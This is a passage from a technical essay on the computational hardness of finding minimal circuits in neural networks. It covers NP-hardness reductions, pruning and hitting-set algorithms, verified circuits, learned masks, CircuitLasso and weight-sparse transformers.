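The data can't be the whole explanation either, because the training method matters. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Unfinished training also contributes. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, two runs with the same starting weights but different data order began with identical columns, and their match rate fell to 30% by the end. The match rate for runs with different starting weights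 rose to only 20%. If both pairs had settled on one best dictionary, both rates would be close to 100%.

On this evidence, non-uniqueness explains the unstable features of language models better than bad minima do, though unfinished training adds to the disagreement between runs. A more direct test would compare the losses of fully trained runs on new activations. Clearly different losses would suggest bad minima, while nearly equal losses would suggest that there are several good dictionaries. If there are several, even a convex loss wouldn't have made the runs agree, because a convex function can have many minimisers, like the tied codes in the set-cover example.

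## Is finding the smallest circuit also hard?

Finding the smallest set of a network's components that does a job is NP-hard, even for a single input. It is hard although researchers know the components from the start and so don't face the problem of an unknown dictionary.

In a network with n components, a mask z selects a circuit. Zero-ablation sets the output of every component with zᵢ = 0 to zero and runs the rest of the network as usual. The circuit is faithful on a set of inputs if its output equals the full network's on each of them, and the goal is to find the faithful mask with the lowest L0 count. Zero-ablation is the simplest rule to analyse, and the search is already hard under it. Critics object that zero is an arbitrary value, which a component might never output in normal use.

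### A reduction with one hidden layer

The link with linear systems is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. On a fixed input, each hidden unit adds a vector to the output, equal to its activation times its outgoing weights. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix A and the full network's output is y, then a mask z is faithful exactly when Az = y. This is sparse coding, except that the entries of z can only be 0 or 1 and we already know one solution, the mask that keeps every unit.

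The following reduction from exact cover is an illustration, not a published theorem. Give the network one hidden unit for each 3-set, which adds 1 to the outputs for the set's three elements. Then add one more unit, whose vector is all ones minus the sum of all the others. The full network therefore outputs all ones. Here are the units for the earlier instance with six elements and four sets:

| Unit | Contribution to the six outputs |
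|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| {4,5,6} | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) |
| {1,4,5} | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) |
| {2,4,6} | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Extra unit | (−1, −1, 0, −2, −1, −1) |
| Full network | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |

If a circuit leaves out the extra unit, its output is all ones exactly when its sets contain every element once, so it is faithful if and only if it is an exact cover. If a circuit keeps the extra unit but leaves out some set, the outputs for that set's elements are too low and nothing else can raise them, so the circuit isn't faithful. A proper subset of the units is therefore faithful only if it is an exact cover. In the example, the first two units form the only such circuit.

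So it is NP-hard even to decide whether any unit can be removed. If there is an exact cover, the smallest circuit has q units, and if there isn't, the smallest circuit is the whole network, with m + 1 units. We can widen this gap by including r copies of every set, which doesn't change whether an exact cover exists but gives the whole network more than rq units. No polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee a circuit within a factor of r of the smallest, unless P = NP.

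Pruning one unit at a time also fails on the example. Removing any single unit from the full network changes the output, so pruning stops with all five units, although two are enough.

### One input or every input

Adolfi and colleagues prove their results for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers. The hidden neurons use ReLU, the outputs are 0 or 1, and each neuron counts as a component. Transformers contain MLPs, so the results are also relevant to searches for circuits of individual neurons in language models.

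For a single input, deciding whether a faithful circuit with at most a given number of neurons exists is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. It belongs to NP because we can check a proposed circuit by running it once.

The hardness proof reduces the clique problem to finding a small circuit. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two share an edge, and deciding whether a graph has a clique of k vertices is NP-hard. The proof turns the graph into a network with one input neuron, one neuron per vertex, one per edge and one output neuron. An edge neuron is active only if the circuit keeps the neurons for both of its endpoints. The output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are active. A set of k vertices has that many edges only if it is a clique, and no smaller set can have as many. A faithful circuit with k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons, k vertex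 neurons and the input and output neurons therefore exists if and only if the graph has a clique of k vertices.

The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. It is then complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems of deciding whether some x exists such that a condition holds for every y, where the condition is easy to check for any given x and y. Here x is the circuit and y is the input. The obvious way to check a proposed circuit is to run it on every input, and a network with 30 binary inputs has about a billion input combinations. The proof starts from the logic problem of deciding, given a list of clauses where every assignment of values to the variables makes at least one clause true, whether some k of the clauses are enough to guarantee this.

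A computer can quickly translate any NP-complete problem into the problem of whether a logical formula is satisfiable. That problem is also NP-hard, but good solvers exist for it, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them for the single-input version. The version that covers every input has no such quick translation unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same class, which would surprise most complexity theorists.

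They also analyse other questions that researchers ask about circuits:

| Question about a network | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can fixing at most k neurons at a given value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons have a member in every faithful circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
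| Does the output survive every removal of up to k neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not another? | Polynomial time | Open |

The class coNP is like NP, except that the evidence a computer can check quickly is for a "no" answer rather than a "yes". For the question about surviving removals, that evidence is a removal that changes the output. The question is manageable when the chosen set is small, since a set of 20 neurons has only about a million possible removals to try.

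The question in the last row of the table is easy because each neuron can be tested separately. The other questions are about groups of neurons, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Certifying that a circuit works on every input can be much harder than testing it on one. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on test data but not elsewhere. But a circuit can also fail on new inputs because the search never required it to work there, and this would happen even if both problems were easy.

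### Shallow networks and approximate answers

An NP-hard problem can be manageable if some aspect of it stays small. An algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time is a function of that aspect, called the parameter, times a fixed power of the input size. With parameter k and input size n, a running time of 2^k · n² qualifies, but n^k doesn't. Problems that are W[1]-hard, such as finding a clique of k vertices, have no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

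Finding a small faithful circuit is W[1]-hard even when the parameters include the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the size of the circuit. This is because the network in the clique proof always has four layers, one input, one output and weights of at most 1, however large the graph is, and the circuit's size depends only on k. A shallow network can therefore be as hard to search as a deep one. Fixing both depth and width helps, but only because it limits the total number of neurons and so the number of subsets to try.

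Approximating the smallest circuit is also hard. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum. They also rule out polynomial-time approximation schemes, which would get within any chosen percentage of the minimum. The second result alone doesn't rule out an algorithm that always comes within a factor of two, but the exact-cover illustration does, at least for networks with many outputs.

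Three further results cover algorithms that can occasionally fail. One kind is wrong on only a small number of instances, another answers each instance correctly with high probability, and the third is always correct but occasionally slow.

### What a fast search can find

A researcher might give up on the smallest circuit and ask only for one with no obvious waste. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as a faithful circuit with at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit unfaithful. They find one by binary search:

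1. Put the neurons in some order and consider removing the first one, the first two, and so on. Removing none leaves a faithful circuit, and removing all of them doesn't.
2. Test the circuit halfway between the largest removal known to work and the smallest known to fail.
3. Repeat until the two removals differ by one neuron. Return the circuit that works, with that neuron as its breaking point.

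Each test halves the range, so a network with a million neurons needs about 20 tests. The order can come from any heuristic, such as one based on gradients, and a good order tends to give a smaller circuit.

The guarantee is weak. In the six-component network from earlier, the components combine by exclusive-or to compute x₂. If the order starts with the component that computes x₂, both tests fail and the search returns the whole network. In the reverse order, it returns the x₂ component and both copies of x₁. Either way, it misses the circuit that contains only the x₂ component.

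Hadad and colleagues use this network to distinguish four grades of minimality:

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | x₂ and both copies of x₁ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | x₁ and "x₁ exclusive-or x₂" |
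| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | x₂ |

Each grade implies the ones above it. The paper's example of the weakest grade is the first five components, leaving out the sixth, which is always 0. But removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal. All six components are a better example, because the one that is always 0 can be removed without breaking the circuit.

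The simplest algorithm they analyse goes through the components once and removes each one if the circuit stays faithful without it. Many existing methods work roughly this way, including the automated circuit discovery algorithm of Conmy and colleagues (2023), which removes a component if the effect on behaviour is small enough. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit after at most about n² tests, where n is the number of components. The circuit may not be subset-minimal, because two components may be removable only together.

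Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size. The exact-cover illustration seems to show that this is hard for a single input. The only faithful circuits in that network are the exact covers and the whole network, so an algorithm that returned a subset-minimal circuit would also find an exact cover whenever there is one. The networks Adolfi and colleagues study have outputs of 0 or 1, but the same reduction works for them if each output in the illustration is replaced with two thresholds, one for "at least 1" and one for "at most 1".

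### When adding components can't hurt

Pruning does much better when faithfulness is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the pass ended with a circuit C, but some smaller part of C was also faithful. Take a component of C outside that part. When the algorithm tested this component, removing it would have left a circuit that still contained the smaller part. That circuit would have been faithful by monotonicity, so the algorithm would have removed the component, contradicting its presence in C.

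Neither example so far is monotone. Adding a copy of x₁ to the x₂ component makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and so does adding a set to an exact cover.

Monotonicity also gives a way to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Under monotonicity, a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains at least one component from every blocking set. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set with this property, called a minimum hitting set.

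For example, suppose a network has components a, b, c and d, and a circuit is faithful if it contains a together with either b or both c and d. The minimal blocking sets are {a}, {b,c} and {b,d}, and their minimum hitting set is {a,b}. A single pass that tests b first removes it and ends with {a,c,d}, which is subset-minimal but has one more component than {a,b}.

The algorithm lists the blocking sets with one component, then those with two, and so on. After each round, it solves the hitting-set problem for the blocking sets found so far. If the answer is a faithful circuit, it is the smallest one. If not, its size is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In the example, the first round gives {a}, which isn't faithful, so the smallest circuit has at least one component. The second round gives {a,b}.

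| Algorithm | Tests needed | Guarantee in general | Guarantee if faithfulness is monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log n | Quasi-minimal | Quasi-minimal |
| One pass | n | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | Subset-minimal |
| Repeated passes | Up to about n² | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal |
| Hitting sets | Exponentially many at worst | None | Cardinally minimal, if run to the end |

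The hitting-set problem is itself NP-hard, though modern solvers often handle it well. Listing the blocking sets is another obstacle in large networks. A network with 31 components has about 5,000 candidate sets of up to three components, but one with 100,000 components has about 170 trillion.

Hadad and colleagues also give a condition that makes faithfulness monotone. The circuit must match the network on every input in some region, whatever values the removed components take from a region at least as large. Roughly, when we add a component back, it takes a value that the smaller circuit has already been tested with.

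The proof also assumes that the values of different components can combine freely. If one component takes some value on one input, and another component takes some value on a second input, then a single input must exist that produces both values. This is a strong assumption for a trained network. For example, if two neurons compute the same property, no input makes one active and the other inactive.

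### Circuits with verified guarantees

Testing a circuit on a few inputs doesn't guarantee how it behaves on the inputs in between, so Hadad and colleagues replace these tests with proofs. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network that takes a single input and returns both outputs. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ everywhere in the region.

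They ran the one-pass algorithm on four small vision models, once testing circuits on sampled images and once proving that they held for all small changes to those images. Each circuit had to match the network on a batch of three images, with everything outside the circuit zero-ablated. The table gives averages over at least 100 batches per model. "Holds nearby" is the share of circuits from the sampled-image tests that also stayed within the tolerance under every small change.

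| Model's task | Components | Size, sampled | Holds nearby | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The sampled versions took less than half a second each. All the verified circuits hold nearby by construction, and they are only slightly larger.

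The low percentages depend partly on how strictly we define faithfulness. For the digits, a circuit counted as faithful if its score for the correct class stayed within 2.0 of the full network's score. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, 73% of the sampled circuits stayed faithful on nearby inputs. The size comparison also changed, with the sampled circuits averaging 5.2 neurons and the verified ones 12.0.

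Under stronger guarantees, a verified circuit can contain nearly the whole network, and such a circuit explains little even if it is as small as the test allows. When the allowed change to each pixel of the digit images rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average verified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. In another experiment, the circuits had to tolerate a range of values for the removed components instead of just zero, and the verified circuits for CIFAR-10 kept about 66 of the 72 filters.

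The hitting-set algorithm ran only on the digit network, for 50 individual images and with blocking sets of at most three neurons. In some runs, the one-pass circuit was the same size as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists if faithfulness is monotone there. The hitting-set algorithm was the slowest of those compared.

Counting tests understates how much computation all these methods need, because each test is itself a hard problem. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Hadad and colleagues limited the main search in each query to 45 seconds, and they acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

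### Explanations made of inputs

Researchers also look for small explanations among a network's inputs. A sufficient reason for an output is a set of input entries whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other entries take. For example, if a network computes "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃" and receives (1,1,1), then x₃ = 1 is a sufficient reason on its own.

Barceló and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason for an MLP's output, and Adolfi and colleagues strengthened the known results by proving that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Without a hidden layer, the problem is easy because the output depends on a single weighted sum. We can add input entries to the reason one at a time, starting with those that do most to secure the output, and stop when the remaining entries can't change it.

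A sufficient reason is harder to check than a circuit under zero-ablation. Zero-ablation sets each removed component to zero, so one run shows whether the circuit is faithful on a given input. A sufficient reason has to hold for every value of the removed entries, and circuits that must stay faithful over a range of replacement values have the same difficulty.

In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies the related question of whether a single set of inputs is enough to determine a system's decisions in every case. If every combination of input values can occur, there is exactly one smallest set, consisting of the inputs that can each affect a decision when changed alone. But checking that a given input is unnecessary is coNP-complete when a compact circuit describes the system. If some combinations never occur, there can be several minimal sets, and deciding whether one is within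 a given size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Simas illustrates the difference between tested inputs and all inputs with a classifier that reads digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 are necessary over all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Proving this did not require trying every input because the classifier is a decision tree, which divides the inputs into boxes with one prediction each.

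### Are trained networks hard instances?

The hardness proofs use networks whose connections are chosen freely to encode a clique problem, so they may apply little to the networks that researchers study. Training may give those networks regularities that make small circuits easy to find. The decision tree shows how much a known structure can help.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have such a structure but think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often disagree with one another, return circuits that aren't faithful, or keep unnecessary components. We would expect these problems if researchers want minimal circuits but use fast algorithms that find quasi-minimal ones. They add that anyone who thinks circuits are easier to find in trained networks should identify the structure responsible, so that algorithms can use it.

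If circuit-finding methods disagree or keep unnecessary components, that is weak evidence that finding the smallest circuit is hard. Methods could disagree because they use different replacement values for removed components or different tests of faithfulness, in which case their correct answers would differ. A method can also keep unnecessary components because it never tries removing them in pairs, even on a network where a better algorithm would quickly find the minimum.

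Their result about algorithms that are wrong on only a small number of instances also doesn't rule out an algorithm that is right on nearly all networks. In this kind of theorem, "a small number" usually means one that grows polynomially with instance size. The number of instances grows exponentially, so an algorithm could make more errors than that and still be right on nearly all of them.

Redundancy is one structure that trained networks might plausibly have. If many different circuits produce the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one. Adolfi and colleagues point out that these circuits would be competing explanations, and a researcher would have no obvious reason to prefer the one the search found. Measuring this redundancy directly is also hard, because counting the faithful circuits up to a given size is #P-complete and so at least as hard as any problem in NP.

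Better evidence would come from trained networks whose smallest circuit size is known. The digit experiment by Hadad and colleagues provides some, since simple pruning sometimes reached the lower bound there. But its network of 31 neurons has only about two billion possible circuits, few enough for a computer to try them all if each test were quick. We can't tell from this experiment how close pruning comes to the minimum in a network with thousands of components.

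## Can circuit search be relaxed in the same way?

The L1 relaxation works with strengths that vary continuously, whereas a mask either keeps a component or removes it. We could relax circuit search by letting each mask entry take any value from 0 to 1, so that an entry of ½ halves the component's output. We would then minimise the sum of the entries, which is the mask's L1 norm. For a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, the relaxed search is a linear program, but its solution may not be a circuit.

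### Masking and refitting

The following network is an illustration and doesn't come from a published paper. It has five hidden units, which add these vectors to the outputs on a fixed input:

| Unit | Contribution to the six outputs |
|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| {1,4,5} | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) |
| {2,4,6} | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) |
| {3,5,6} | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1) |
| Fifth unit | (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1) |
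| Full network | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |

Each output receives a 1 from exactly two of the sets, and the fifth unit lowers the total from 2 to 1. A mask z is therefore faithful if zᵢ + zⱼ − z₅ = 1 for every pair of sets. The first four entries must be equal, as in the earlier exact-cover instance with these four sets, so each is (1 + t)/2 when z₅ = t.

If every entry must be 0 or 1, t can't be 0, because the other entries would then be ½, so the only faithful mask has t = 1 and keeps all five units. If entries can lie between 0 and 1, their sum is 2 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0. If they can be any real numbers, the L1 norm is 2|1 + t| + |t|, which is smallest at t = −1.

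| Entries allowed | Solution with the lowest L1 norm | Units used | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Between 0 and 1 | (½, ½, ½, ½, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Any real number | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 |

Rounding the relaxed mask doesn't give a faithful circuit, because rounding the halves up makes every output 2 and rounding them down makes every output 0. The relaxed mask does give a lower bound of two units on the size of a faithful circuit, but the smallest one has five.

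In the last row of the table, L1 minimisation (basis pursuit) finds the sparsest code. Every vector in the null space is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1, 2), whose largest entry is a third of its L1 norm, so the null space property holds for k = 1 and guarantees this result. But this code isn't a circuit. The fifth unit lowers every output by 1 in the network, and the code reverses the sign of that contribution to make the unit produce the whole output.

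The L1 guarantees apply to refitting, which means finding the fewest of the units' vectors that could rebuild the output if we rescaled them. Someone who wants to know how the network produces its output needs masking instead, which means finding which units are enough to produce the output without rescaling.

Relaxed masks can still give the right answer. The previous section's example has the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {1,4,5} and {2,4,6} and an extra unit, and every solution has the form (1, 1, t, t, t). Minimising the sum gives t = 0, which is the two-unit circuit that pruning one unit at a time missed. Whenever the relaxed solution contains only zeros and ones, it is a smallest faithful circuit, because no circuit can have a lower sum.

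### Random gates

One way to discourage halves is to treat zⱼ as the probability of keeping unit j. Barth and von Petersenn derive a formula for the average squared error over such random masks. If the columns aⱼ of A are the units' contributions and y is the full output, the average is

‖y − Az‖² + the sum of zⱼ(1 − zⱼ)‖aⱼ‖² over all units j.

The first term is the error of the average output. The second is the variance that the random gates add, and it disappears only when every gate is always open or always closed. The original formula also includes adjustable strengths, which are fixed at 1 here because masking doesn't rescale the units.

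For the mask with four halves, the first term is zero and the second is 4 × ¼ × 3 = 3. Suppose we also add a penalty of λ = 0.1 for each unit, multiplied by its probability. The total loss is then 3.2 for this mask and only 0.5 for the full mask. The average loss over random masks can't be lower than the loss of the best single mask, so some mask of zeros and ones always achieves the minimum.

Random gates have the right minimum, but the added term makes the problem non-convex, so finding that minimum is hard again. If we keep only {1,2,3} and {1,4,5}, the outputs are (2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and the cost is 2.2. Removing either unit raises the cost to 3.1, adding a third set raises it to 3.3, and adding the fifth unit raises it to 8.3. Because the cost is linear in each gate separately, any small change to this mask also raises the cost. Gradient descent would therefore stay at this mask if it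 reached it, even though the full mask has less than a quarter of the cost.

They can still work well in practice. Barth and von Petersenn built a linear regression method on their formula, with adjustable strengths, and ran it from many starting points at once to avoid poor minima. In nearly all their tests, it predicted better than the lasso, and it was consistently among the best methods at finding the true support. It took roughly 14 to 26 times as long as the relaxed lasso, a variant with less shrinkage.

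### Learning masks by gradient descent

The formula for random gates requires the output to be linear in the gates. In deeper networks it isn't, so methods that learn masks have to run the network with its gates partly open or randomly sampled. They freeze the network's weights and adjust one number per gate by gradient descent. Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced an early method of this kind, subnetwork probing, in 2021. In a comparison by Conmy and colleagues, it did worse than their own greedy search.

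*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts the gates on edges, the connections through which one component reads another's output. When a gate is closed, the later component receives the earlier one's output on a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with a name changed. When a gate is half open, the later component receives the average of the original and corrupted outputs.

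To push gates towards 0 or 1, they use the hard concrete distribution. Training proceeds as follows:

1. For each gate, draw a random number between 0 and 1 from a smooth distribution that training can shift up or down.
2. Stretch the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then clip the result back to between 0 and 1. Values below 0 become exactly 0, and values above 1 become exactly 1.
3. Run the network with these gates and measure how far its predictions are from the full network's. Add a penalty that pushes the share of closed gates towards a target, and update the distributions.
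4. After training, set each gate to 0 or 1 using a threshold such as 0.5.

Clipping lets the gates close completely during training, while the smooth distribution still provides a gradient. The training penalizes the number of open gates, not their L1 norm. Edge gates alone often failed to produce very sparse circuits, so Bhaskar and colleagues added gates for whole components, which can remove many edges at once.

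"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compares Edge Pruning with two other methods on GPT-2 Small. In one test, indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. When the sentences came from 30 templates, Edge Pruning's circuit had 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's and was equally faithful. Edge Pruning also found the exact circuits in two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs.

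The method also ran on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. On a task that involves evaluating logical expressions, circuits with roughly 1,550 edges, about 0.04% of the total, matched the full model's performance. This shows that a small circuit exists, but without a lower bound on circuit size we can't tell how close it is to the smallest one.

Other methods put gates on different parts of the network. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) learns masks for whole blocks and for individual neurons. DiscoGP, the method in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), masks edges and individual weights together. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to acoustic models.

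### Why nonlinearity removes convexity

Suppose that two components each output 1, and the next layer passes on the larger of the two values. If the outputs are multiplied by nonnegative masks z₁ and z₂, ReLU neurons can compute the larger value as z₁ + ReLU(z₂ − z₁). The full network and either component alone give an output of 1. The mask (½,½), halfway between (1,0) and (0,1), gives ½. The error is zero for both single-component circuits but positive halfway between them, so it isn't convex in the masks.

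Here it doesn't matter which circuit the search finds, because both have one component. But suppose one route needs one component and the other needs three. If the longer route is already open, opening the shorter one slightly adds to the penalty without changing the output, so gradient descent can settle on the longer route. Gates in successive layers cause another problem. Their effects multiply, so a signal that passes through two half-open gates can arrive at a quarter of its strength.

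The example also shows that different methods can favour different circuits. DiscoGP requires the rest of the network to perform almost at random once the circuit is removed. If the circuit contains only one of the two components, the other still produces the right output, so DiscoGP's objective favours keeping both, even though the smallest faithful circuit has only one.

Some methods avoid searching over masks. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) describes "soft circuits" as a continuous relaxation, but it scores each edge by how much performance changes when that edge alone is removed. To get an ordinary circuit, Sun keeps the 200 components with the highest scores. This is fast, and Sun reports that similar approximations work well in practice. But both components in the example above score zero, because removing either one alone changes nothing,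 so a ranking would put them below any component with even a slight effect.

### CircuitLasso

A circuit search can stay convex if it replaces masking with regression. Yin, Wei and colleagues do this with CircuitLasso (*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, 2026). For each component, they record its activation on many inputs and put these values in a vector y. The activations of all earlier components on the same inputs form the columns of D. They solve the lasso with this y and D, and each nonzero entry of x represents an edge from an earlier component. The network's layers determine which components come first, so the method doesn't have to search over possible orders. It needs one forward pass per input to collect the activations and no backward passes.

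Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, using 16 synthetic tasks and the indirect object task. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing each edge, and with EAP-ig, a variant that uses integrated gradients. They counted the edges that each method wrongly added or missed.

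CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors across all 17 tasks, compared with 2.98 for EAP-ig and 3.61 for EAP. The table's figures for the indirect object task are approximate because they were calculated by subtracting the synthetic results from these averages.

| Method | Errors per synthetic task | Errors, indirect object task | True edges found, synthetic tasks | Average time, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
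| CircuitLasso | 2.35 | About 16 | 40% | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP-ig | 2.19 | About 16 | 49% | 49.1 seconds |
| EAP | 3.08 | About 12 | 30% | 33.7 seconds |
| Returning no edges | 3.31 | Not applicable | 0% | None |

CircuitLasso is clearly faster than EAP-ig, and its accuracy is close. But the synthetic circuits have only 3.31 edges on average, so returning no edges would give 3.31 errors. In the nine tasks whose circuits have two edges, CircuitLasso found one edge in seven and neither in two. Since the two methods have similar accuracy, both miss many of the true edges on this benchmark. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso reduced the average over all 17 tasks to 2.84 errors but took 3.7 times as long.

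CircuitLasso is also a refitting method, and it never tests what happens when a component is removed. In the five-unit network, the first output is a₁ + a₂ − a₅, where a₁, a₂ and a₅ are the activations of the first, second and fifth units. If these activations are equal on every input, the output equals their shared value. The lasso could then predict the output from the fifth unit alone with a positive coefficient, although that unit's true effect is negative. It would never return the true coefficients (1, 1, −1), because their L1 norm is 3 and a single coefficient of 1 fits equally well. Removing the fifth unit would reveal its true effect.

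Yin and colleagues say they don't rely on identifiability theorems, which give the conditions under which data determine the true graph. Those theorems assume that the model includes all the common causes, that the noise is independent and that the equations have the right form. These assumptions hold only approximately in transformers. Yin and colleagues describe the regression as a surrogate for finding the strongest dependencies and warn against reading its coefficients as exact causal effects. They expect the lasso to find roughly the right edges when the linear model is moderately wrong, but they don't test the irrepresentable condition, which can fail even when the model is exact.

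Yin and colleagues' results on language show the problem with correlated columns. They applied CircuitLasso to SAE features from GPT-2 Small, using 8,551 sentences labelled for grammaticality. One edge connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". They call this a spurious correlation that probably arose because the two concepts often occurred in the same sentences.

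The L1 penalty also left many features in the explanation. To predict grammaticality from the last layer's 32,768 features, they chose the λ with the highest test accuracy, 72.8%. About 4,600 of the coefficients (14%) still had absolute values above 0.41, and the largest was 12.3. They then focused on the few largest. The λ that predicts best therefore doesn't necessarily give a circuit a person can read.

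CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed because, unlike learning masks, its regression splits into separate convex problems and doesn't require backward passes through the model. Yin and colleagues object that learned masks need a separate parameter for each edge, and two layers with 32,768 features each have about a billion possible edges between them. But their own method also needs a coefficient for each edge. They leave an experimental comparison with learned masks to future work.

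### Training networks with fewer connections

Another option is to change the network so that its circuits are smaller. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. This limits the L0 count directly, without an L1 penalty. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

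Gao and colleagues then searched for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. They learned a mask with a gate for each neuron or other small part of the model. Each gate was fully open or closed whenever the model ran, but training replaced the step between 0 and 1 with a smooth curve to compute gradients. The loss combined task error with the number of open gates. They report that this method found much smaller circuits than ranking parts by estimated importance.

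At any given task error, circuits in the weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. It detects the opening quotation mark, records its type and copies that type to the end of the string.

Some of the difference comes from how Gao and colleagues count edges. They count each nonzero weight between two parts of the circuit, and almost every weight in a dense model is nonzero. Ten neurons reading from ten channels would have 100 edges in a dense model but could have far fewer in a sparse one. The extra edges still give a reader more to follow. But the pruning method doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit in either model, so we don't know the ratio between the smallest possible sizes. Gao and colleagues had to remove some unnecessary parts by hand, so the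 method didn't always reach even a locally minimal circuit.

A second circuit allowed a stronger test than pruning. The model chooses between one and two closing brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text to estimate how deeply a list is nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and the unpruned model did make this mistake.

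Weight sparsity greatly reduces a model's capability. For a model of fixed total size, more zeros meant smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think these models are unlikely ever to be as capable as the best dense ones.

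Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation marks and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test involving colons had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

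### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition changes the list of components instead of training a new model. Gao and colleagues cite two such methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (Braun et al., 2025) and stochastic parameter decomposition (Bushnaq et al., 2025). Both are designed to split a network's weights into a sum of simple components with sparse causal attributions.

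A sparsity penalty could help choose between different ways of splitting the same weight matrix into parts. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional input unchanged. We can split its weight matrix into one part that copies the first coordinate and another that copies the second, or into one part that copies the component along (1,1) and another that copies the component along (1,−1). For the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), the first split needs one active part per input and the second needs two, so a penalty on the number of active parts favours the first. For the inputs (1,1) and (1,−1), the penalty favours the second.

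The penalty can therefore help choose between decompositions, but as in dictionary learning, it doesn't make the joint search convex.

### Recovering a sparse network from its behaviour

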